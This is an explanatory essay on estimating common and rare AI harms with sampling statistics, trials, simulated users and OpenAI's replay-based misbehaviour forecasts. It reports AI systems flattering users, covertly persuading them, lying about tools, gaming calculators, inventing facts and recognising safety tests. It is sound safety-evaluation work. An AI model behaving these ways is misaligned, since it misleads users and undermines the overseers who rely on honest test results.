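# Predicting how populations of users respond to AI systems, and estimating rare severe harms

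## What averages over many users show, and what samples miss

Forecasting how a population will respond to an AI system means estimating the share of users, conversations or messages with a given outcome. A chatbot company cannot foresee what any one person will do after reading an answer, but it can often predict fairly closely what share of a million people will follow a recommendation or come back the next day. The same methods fail when the outcome is rare and severe, such as a conversation after which somebody comes to serious harm. Basic statistics explains both results, and insurers know much of it from their work on fires and car crashes.

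### Why an insurer can predict claims

Anderson and Brown (2005), in *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries, describe a car owner who has an 80% chance of no accident in a year and a 20% chance of one. Of all accidents, 50% cost 500, 40% cost 5,000, and 10% destroy the car, which costs 15,000. Weighting each cost by its probability gives an expected loss of 750 a year, but no owner pays that amount, since most pay nothing and a few pay 15,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes spread around their average, is 2,442, more than three times the average.

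Suppose an insurer covers 100 such owners and expects to pay 75,000 in total. The spread of the total grows only to 24,418, because one owner's year without a crash offsets another's crash. Relative to the expected total, the spread falls from 3.26 to 0.326. With 10,000 owners it would be about 0.033, and the insurer could set next year's premiums with some confidence without knowing anything about who will crash. In general, if each owner has expected loss μ and standard deviation σ, the total for n owners has expected value nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so the relative spread is σ/(μ√n).

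By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from a population approaches the population's true average as the number of draws grows. The draws must be independent and must come from the population being estimated, and an insurer who ignores either condition risks bankruptcy.

The cases must be independent, meaning that one loss does not make another more likely. Anderson and Brown's example is that no insurer would cover all the stores in one area against fire, since a fire in one can spread to the rest. The sample must also be representative, which here means that every member of the population of interest had a known chance of selection. If an insurer priced policies for teenage drivers using the claims of retired teachers, adding more teachers would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI systems, because one faulty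 model can affect all its users at once and next year's users may not resemble this year's. The rest of the arithmetic assumes that both conditions hold.

### The margin of error for a common response

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users will act on a certain kind of suggestion. Count each user as 1 if they act and 0 if they do not. If the true share is p, a single user's score has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent users has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error of the rate:

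standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 200 of 10,000 sampled users act on a system's suggestion, the estimated rate is 2%, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate captures the true rate in about 95% of samples, so the true rate plausibly lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. If 100 million people later use the system, the developer can expect roughly 1.7 to 2.3 million of them to act on the suggestion.

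The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the population, so 10,000 well-chosen users are as informative about a hundred million people as about one million. Halving the margin takes four times as many users, here 40,000.

### A harm that strikes once in a million conversations

If a harm occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain an average of 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 cases. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%.

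The standard error, by the same formula as before, is ten times as large as the rate itself. No sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true rate. Ninety-nine samples in a hundred give an estimate of zero, and the remaining one almost always contains a single case, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000, a hundred times too high.

The expected number of cases is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing at least one. If cases occur at rate p over n conversations, the expected count is np, and the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) for small p. The two are nearly equal while np is far below 1. As np increases further, the expected count keeps growing while the chance of at least one case approaches 100%.

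| Conversations | Expected cases at one in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

A sample of a million conversations would miss a one-in-a-million harm more than a third of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes testing a new model on a large sample of past conversations, but acknowledges that a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one is about 9.5%. Once the model has held a few billion conversations in public use, the same failure will have happened several hundred times.

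### What a clean test rules out

Testers who find no failures still learn something, and it is possible to say exactly how much. Suppose n independent conversations contain no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Ask how high p could be before a clean result becomes a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

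Doctors have used this shortcut for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They advised using it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small early drug trials. For 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%. The gap soon becomes negligible for larger samples.

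If 10,000 test conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 300,000 failures. The test result is also consistent with a model that never fails. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million conversations without a failure, each checked by a grader (a person or another model that labels conversations).

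Safety tests for chatbots are often too small to rule out rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.57%, or one in 175. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass the whole test 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would pass 77% of the time, so a clean score hardly helps to tell the two apart. More common failures are much easier to detect. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on 1% of requests, 299 requests are enough to catch at least one failure with 95% probability.

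Drug regulators accept bounds of this size. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), recommends that about 1,500 people take a new long-term medicine for a non-life-threatening condition before approval. If none of them suffers a given side effect, its rate is probably below one in 500. But the guidance asks for only 100 people to take the drug for a full year. If a side effect takes a year to develop and none of those 100 people suffers it, its rate is probably below 3%.

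The sample also shrinks within any subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, notes that the rule applies to age and sex groups separately. If 200 of a developer's 10,000 clean conversations were with teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 1.5%, fifty times the bound for all users.

The number 3/n is an upper bound and should not be used as an estimate. Suppose two models show no failures in testing, one over 1,000 conversations and the other over 100,000. Their upper bounds differ a hundredfold, so a forecast that used the bounds as estimates would rate the first model a hundred times as dangerous, even though only the amount of testing differs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper bounds in later decisions for the sake of caution, and argues that it is "better to be candid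 than conservative". It recommends combining the clean result with what is known from other sources and reporting the whole range of uncertainty that remains.

### How many cases a precise estimate takes

Ruling out a high rate takes less data than measuring a low one. For rare independent events, the number of cases k in a sample has a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k. This error depends on the number of cases, whatever the sample size, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100 cases. A developer can expect to find 100 cases among 5,000 users if the rate is 2%, but needs 100 million conversations if the rate is one in a million.

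In *Credibility*, a textbook chapter on how far insurers should trust their own claims data, Mahler and Dean (2001) calculate that with 100 expected claims, the observed number falls within 10% of the true average only 68% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 384 expected claims. Actuaries commonly use a benchmark of 1,082 claims, enough to come within 5% of the true average 90% of the time. Dividing the benchmark by the claim rate gives the amount of data needed, so a home insurer who sees 0.04 claims per house each year needs about 27,000 house-years of records. By the same calculation, a developer needs more than a billion conversations to estimate the rate of a harm that occurs once in a million conversations.

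Insurers seldom wait that long. When their own claims are too few they mix them with other information, according to the formula

estimate = Z × (own observation) + (1 − Z) × (other information)

where Z, the credibility, runs from 0 to 1. A driver who has had three accidents in five years, in a population that averages one, is probably worse than average but also probably unlucky, and the best forecast lies somewhere between the two rates. If 1,000 carpenters deserve full credibility, Mahler and Dean give 100 carpenters about 32%, which is the square root of a tenth. On the same scale, with 1,082 claims as full credibility, a sample that should contain 0.01 cases earns a weight of 0.3%. Nearly all of the estimate then comes from the "other information". For a car insurer that means decades of accident records. For a new AI model it means the record of earlier models and somebody's judgement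 about how far the new one differs, a much weaker basis for a number that carries almost all the weight.

### Misbehaviour, response and harm

Much confusion about AI risk figures comes from treating three rates as one. The first is how often a model misbehaves in its answers, which a grader can count from transcripts. The second is how often users respond in a particular way, such as believing the answer, acting on it, or closing the window. The third is how often users are harmed, which depends on what happens next in their lives, often days later and where the developer can't observe it.

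A model can give dangerous advice far more often than that advice injures someone. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one conversation in 1,000, one in 20 people who receive it act on it, and one in 50 of those who act are injured. The injury rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a million conversations. In a billion conversations, the model would give bad advice a million times, 50,000 people would follow it, and 1,000 would be injured.

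Splitting the chain this way helps because each link is common enough to measure with a sample of practical size, even though the full sequence is too rare. But the later links have to be measured on the right people. If volunteers in a study are healthier or more sceptical than the users who ask for medical advice, the study will underestimate the share who act and the share who get hurt, so the estimated rate of harm will be too low. A correct and polite answer can also hurt someone who misreads it, and a count of bad answers will not include that person.

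Even the first step, estimating how often a model fails, depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several language models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and collected 100 answers per prompt from each. Another model graded the answers. Broadwater then multiplied each failure rate by a volume of queries to get expected failures, treating the answers as independent, which he describes as an approximation. If only harmful content counts as failure, Google's small Gemma 3N E4B model would produce 5,361 failures per 100,000 queries and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1,262. If answers that merely fail to refuse a bad request also count, the figures become 19,504 and 1,715. If gibberish counts as well, they are 19,504 and 7,821. Gemma's failure rate is therefore about four, eleven or two and a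 half times that of GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the definition.

Broadwater's grading rules counted a safe, academic discussion of a harmful request as a failure if the model never explicitly refused. Few of those answers would hurt anybody. The prompts also came from a list of risky topics, so the figures apply to 100,000 queries on such topics. A day of ordinary traffic, such as questions about recipes and spreadsheets, would produce far fewer failures.

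A failure's rate depends on whether it is counted per message or per user. If a failure occurs once in a million messages and each user sends 1,000 messages a year, it will reach about one user in 1,000 over the year. Someone who compares a rate per message with a rate per user could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Why severity matters

Risk depends on severity as well as frequency. The FDA's guidance defines risk assessment as identifying the nature, frequency and severity of a product's risks, and insurers keep separate statistics for how often claims arrive and how large they are. In the earlier example of car owners, half of all accidents are repairs costing 500, and together they account for under 7% of the expected cost. The 2% of owners who lose the whole car account for 40% of it. In a sample of 30 owners, there is a slightly better than even chance that nobody lost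 a car. The average loss in samples without a lost car would be about 460, compared with a true average of 750.

An average response can mislead in the same way. Suppose a companion chatbot lifts the mood of 9,990 users in every 10,000 by one point on a 100-point scale and sends the other ten into a crisis that lowers their mood by 50 points. The average change is still a gain of 0.95 points. A trial with 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no one who is badly affected, and including one such person would barely change the average. A developer who looked only at the average would correctly report a small average benefit but miss the crises. Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from such rare, extreme cases.

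Measuring the average severity of harms takes more data than measuring their frequency. Mahler and Dean show that when the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times the mean, an insurer needs nine times as many claims to estimate their average size as to estimate their number with the same precision (13,833 rather than 1,537). Some losses vary far more widely than that.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what developers should do. For common responses, researchers run trials with people and trust the averages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates misbehaviour by replaying past conversations with the new model, and leaves the rarest failures to other methods. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the test queries most likely to draw a bad answer to forecast risks at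 up to a thousand times the number of queries they tested. Kaur argues that when failures are rarer than a certain rate, no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety. The FDA expects some dangers of a new drug to appear only once tens of thousands or millions of patients take it, which is an argument for continuing to count harms after release.

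## Predicting people's average response from trials

Researchers have good reasons to trust a trial's estimate of the average response. If they randomly assign a few thousand people to use a chatbot or not and compare the two groups, the margin of error does not grow with the number of future users, just as it doesn't for a sampled rate. Rare reactions also have little effect on the average. Suppose the outcome is a mood score from 0 to 100, and one user in 10,000 reacts in a way that the trial never captured. However badly those users react, they cannot move the population's average by more than a hundredth of a point, so a trial that misses them completely can still predict the average almost perfectly.

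### How a randomised trial works

People who choose a product differ from people who don't. If lonely people are more likely to download a companion chatbot, comparing users with non-users will make it look as if the chatbot caused loneliness that was already there. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so each group has roughly the same share of lonely people, and of people with traits that nobody thought to measure.

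Each participant has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the product and Y(0) without it. Researchers observe only one of them, so they cannot calculate the effect on any individual, Y(1) − Y(0). They can estimate the average effect by subtracting the mean outcome of the group without the product from that of the group with it. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that difference is σ√(2/n), and the 95% confidence interval follows from it as it does for a single rate.

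Researchers usually recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ, if it exists. That takes about 16σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the response. An effect of half a standard deviation needs 64 people per group, and an effect a tenth as large needs 6,400. If researchers also measure people before the trial, and those scores have a correlation of ρ with the scores after it, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 36% of what it was.

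Companies run the same experiment on live traffic in what they call A/B tests. They randomly assign users to version A or version B of a product, then compare the two groups' logged behavior. Suppose 20% of users come back the next day and a company wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. It needs 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.005², or about 100,000 users per version, which a large chatbot company can reach within hours. A/B tests have an advantage over most academic trials because they observe real users doing what they would do anyway. But users may return because they are satisfied or because they are dependent on the product, and OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for flattering users even though the update had looked good in A/B tests.

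### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Persuasion suits trials because a conversation takes minutes and people can rate their opinions before and after it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

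The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online and 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) and led on all ten policies. That lead disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its messages to human length, so a forecast for one chatbot may not hold for a terser one.

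Participants held between two and three conversations each on average, and one person's answers tend to be similar, so the researchers gave each participant a separate baseline in their statistical model. Treating all 18,978 conversations as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

Effects on opinions and actions need to be measured separately. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who chatted with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note from earlier work that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated,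 so a developer cannot infer the number of donors from the shift in opinion.

The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after their study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again. In that group, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3).

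All these participants had agreed to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

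By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations takes about 120 people per group, and detecting one of 0.034 takes nearly 14,000. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a plain comparison of final answers would put the covert effect between −0.05 and 0.12 standard deviations. A trial of that size can't distinguish a tiny effect from none, but it can show that the covert effect is at most about a third of the open one, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. A shift of one percentage point would still mean a net million changed answers among 100 million users.

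The most likely reason for the gap is that users who never mention the policy never see the argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, noting that AI beats expert persuaders in studies but finding no evidence of such persuasion outside them. That is weaker evidence, because nobody assigns voters to campaigns at random and a shift of a point or two would be hard to notice.

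Even if the 21-point figure is accurate, it would be a bad forecast of the average shift across all users, because few of them will have such a conversation. If one user in 20 had one, the average shift would be about 1 point. This estimate assumes that people who seek out a political argument respond like people whom a researcher assigned to one.

### A month of daily chatbot use

Effects on mood and habits take longer to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 109 people, combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale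 from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on chatbots (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5), meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

The differences between groups were small. After adjustment for starting scores and time spent, people who used the neutral voice ended the month 0.04 points less lonely and 0.07 points less dependent than people who typed. People who used the expressive voice ended it 0.03 points less lonely and 0.11 points less dependent than people who typed. Both voice groups also scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on problematic use. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than people given a free choice of topic, but slightly less dependent.

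Loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small from final scores alone would take about 6,000 people per group, and the trial had about 330 for each mode of conversation. The finding therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for starting scores, and its exact size is somewhat uncertain. A developer could still use it to predict that switching from text to voice will not change users' average loneliness very much, at least in the first month.

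Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

The most worrying finding is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, with less human contact and more problematic use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from about one minute to nearly 28. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so this finding is only a correlation. People whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more.

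Other studies include the comparison group that this one lacked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' well-being relative to students without the app. It also describes a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by contrast, links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people.

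These results can all be true if the people differ. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a further paper on the MIT and OpenAI participants, concludes that AI emotional support is better only for people who choose it, though it shifts preferences even among people who don't. A trial that assigns topics at random averages over many participants who would never have chosen theirs. Companion apps are mostly used by people who went looking for one, so the trial's average may not predict how those users respond.

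### Language models in place of participants

Trials cost money and take weeks, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate users. A simulated user is a model instructed to act as a certain kind of person with a certain goal. Ten thousand simulated conversations cost little and harm no one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents for airlines and shops in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. They then scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success rates and ratings matched those of real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other.

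The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, seldom seemed unsure, and tried something else without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas real customers pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. The models also rated the agent too highly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 overrated its human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. Adding more simulated customers would make the estimates more precise without correcting these errors.

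Most of the models in that comparison are now old, and some newer ones come closer to real behaviour. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly disputed whatever it judged to be false, sometimes including the simulated user's own opinion. On a smaller set of about 200 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more often after a challenge (43.4%) than after an endorsement (23.6%), but at least twice as often as real users in both cases.

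A model can match how often people push back without matching what makes them do it. When Huang showed GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies, its overall rate came closer to the human one, but it still responded to challenges and endorsements almost identically. Developers can use an accurate overall rate to forecast how often people will push back, but to simulate a trial they need the difference between conditions to be right.

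*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with simulated trials, called user drift. Suppose a developer tests two AI health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language about training, and the other talks about exercise in general terms. The model simulating the man fills in whatever the instructions left out, so it may make him a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone who rarely exercises with the other, whereas a real man's past would be the same with either coach.

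Let X be the user's unstated traits and A the version they talk to. In a real trial, the distribution of traits is P(X) in both groups. In a simulated trial it is P(X | A), which can differ between them. For example, suppose athletes give every coach 5 out of 10 and everyone else gives every coach 8. If 70% of the simulated users are athletes with the technical coach and 30% are with the other, the average ratings are 5.9 and 7.1. The simulated trial then shows a 1.2-point difference between the coaches, even though each kind of user rates them equally.

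Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated users, after the conversation, about something the coach could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between the groups, the simulated populations differ too. Writing more traits into the instructions beforehand reduces the bias when those traits are relevant to both the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant traits don't reliably help and can make the bias worse.

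*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants in social science with models. In the largest attempt, covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If both figures held for one model, a significant simulated effect would be about equally likely whether or not real people showed one.

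The remedy that Hullman and colleagues favour keeps some people in the study. In its simplest form the estimate is

average of many simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) over a smaller set of people

The second term corrects the simulator's bias if the people in the smaller set represent the population of interest. The term's margin of error depends on how much the differences vary. If their variance is half that of human answers, half as many people give nearly the same precision as a full human trial. If the simulator tracks people badly, it doesn't reduce the number of people needed. Simulated users also improve when they learn from real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a role-playing model as its simulated user. In a study with 283 people,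 this assistant beat the original 51% of the time, about what chance would give. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time.

### What the average leaves out

Because each participant experiences only one condition, very different populations can produce the same average effect. An average gain of 2 points may mean that everybody gained 2, or that half gained 12 and half lost 8. The average score of a single group can also hide large differences between people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, early emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but with the standard deviation of 0.73 that Fang and colleagues report, several percent of participants could have scored 4 or higher.

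The crises in the earlier companion chatbot example were also not visible in the average, and a trial is even less likely to catch rarer crises. Suppose a wellness assistant raises mood by 2 points on a 100-point scale for 9,999 of every 10,000 users, and sends the other user into a crisis that lowers their mood by 80 points. The average effect is a gain of 1.99 points, but there would be 1,000 crises among ten million users.

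A trial of 1,000 people gives the assistant to 500 of them. The chance that none of the 500 is a one-in-10,000 case is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. Even if all 1,000 used the assistant, the chance would be about 90%. If the 500 included one such person, the group's average would fall by 82/500, or 0.16 points, well below the standard error of 0.63 points for mood scores with a standard deviation of 10.

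Counting crises instead of averaging mood is also difficult because some people would have a crisis even without using a chatbot. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 would have one during the trial anyway and the assistant adds one more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the trial needs 16 × 0.00105/0.0001², or about 1.7 million people in each group. By the rule of three, at least one crisis caused by the assistant is likely among 30,000 users, but showing that the assistant raises the rate takes more than 50 times as many people in each group. A large platform could run an A/B test of that size, but its logs record visits and messages rather than hospital admissions, so researchers turn to clinical records after release.

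### Subgroups and their price

Researchers can look for people who respond differently by calculating the effect separately for subgroups such as teenagers or heavy users, but these estimates are less precise. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the sample, the standard error of its effect is √10, or about 3.2, times that of the whole sample. If a trial is half men and half women, the effect in each half has a standard error √2 times that of the whole, and the difference between the halves has a standard error twice that of the whole. Detecting a gap between men and women as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, and detecting a gap half as large takes sixteen times as many.

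Large trials have enough participants for some subgroup analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants in 14 ways, which gave 49 overlapping groups, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of them. At the usual 5% threshold, 49 tests of nonexistent effects would produce two or three false positives on average, so the researchers used a stricter threshold when they tested which traits mattered. Two of the 14 did, initial attitude to the policy and knowledge of the issue. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it, and it was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

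The MIT and OpenAI trial was too small for this kind of detail. A simple comparison of two of its nine groups would have a standard error of about 0.10 on the loneliness scale, more than twice the largest difference between voice and text. Participants who had used companion chatbots before and those who trusted ChatGPT more ended the month more dependent. Fang and colleagues rightly call these analyses exploratory, since fewer than 300 participants had ever used a companion chatbot and nobody had assigned them to do so.

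When researchers know who is at risk, they can recruit those people directly. If all the crises in the wellness example happened in a group that makes up 1% of users, the rate within that group would be one in 100, and a trial with 300 of its members would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But an ethics board may refuse a trial that is expected to harm participants. Often nobody knows what the vulnerable people have in common, so splitting users by age, sex or past use leaves them spread across all the groups.

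## Forecasting misbehaviour rates by replaying real conversations

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave without recruiting participants, because it already has records of millions of conversations with its previous model. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays a random sample of those conversations with the new model and counts the bad answers, a method the company calls deployment simulation. If the sampled conversations resemble the ones the new model will have, the share of bad answers in the sample predicts the share in real use.

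### What hard prompts cannot measure

Most safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, which testers write by hand, generate with another model, or collect from real requests that earlier models handled badly. These tests show what a model does under pressure, but their failure rates are far higher than those in everyday use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of OpenAI's hard prompts about self-harm. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, graders flagged 5.6 answers in every 100,000 for self-harm, a rate about 900 times lower. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a newer model, that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic.

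Hard prompts also cover only the failures that testers have thought of, and models often recognise them as tests. Replaying ordinary traffic reduces both problems. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's shift towards it because he cares little whether somebody can trick a model into a hateful statement, as long as such statements are rare in practice. That standard is sensible for insults, but not for harms so severe that a single case matters.

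### How a replay works

Suppose people currently use model Y and the developer wants to forecast the behaviour of a new model, X. Deployment simulation has five steps.

1. Researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it. What remains is called the prefix.
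2. X writes the next answer to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches X's answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, write instructions for a grader for each kind, and then freeze those instructions. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
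5. If the developer releases X, the same graders label a sample of its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

In symbols, r(X → Y) is the rate of some misbehaviour when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations, and r(X) is its rate when people actually use X. The method forecasts that r(X) will be about r(X → Y). Researchers freeze the grader's instructions because they could otherwise revise them after release and, even unintentionally, make the forecast fit.

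Each prefix includes Y's earlier answers, and X adds only one answer. The replay therefore misses cases where X would have steered the conversation somewhere else from the start. In preliminary experiments, the OpenAI researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The sample is also limited to conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. It excludes Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history), business accounts, employees, developers' use of the models through the API, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore represent only the remaining traffic. People may well use Temporary Chats for the subjects on which a model's mistakes are most dangerous.

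### Forecasts for three model releases

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of content OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. A GPT-5 model graded every answer.

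The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved their simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. People were already using the model by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day.

Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three models), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That scale treats a forecast of 2 when the true rate is 4 as the same size of error as a forecast of 200 when the true rate is 400, which suits rates that range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The worst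 errors were roughly ten times larger.

The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
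| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 was almost exactly right. A developer who had the forecast before release could have delayed the launch or retrained the model.

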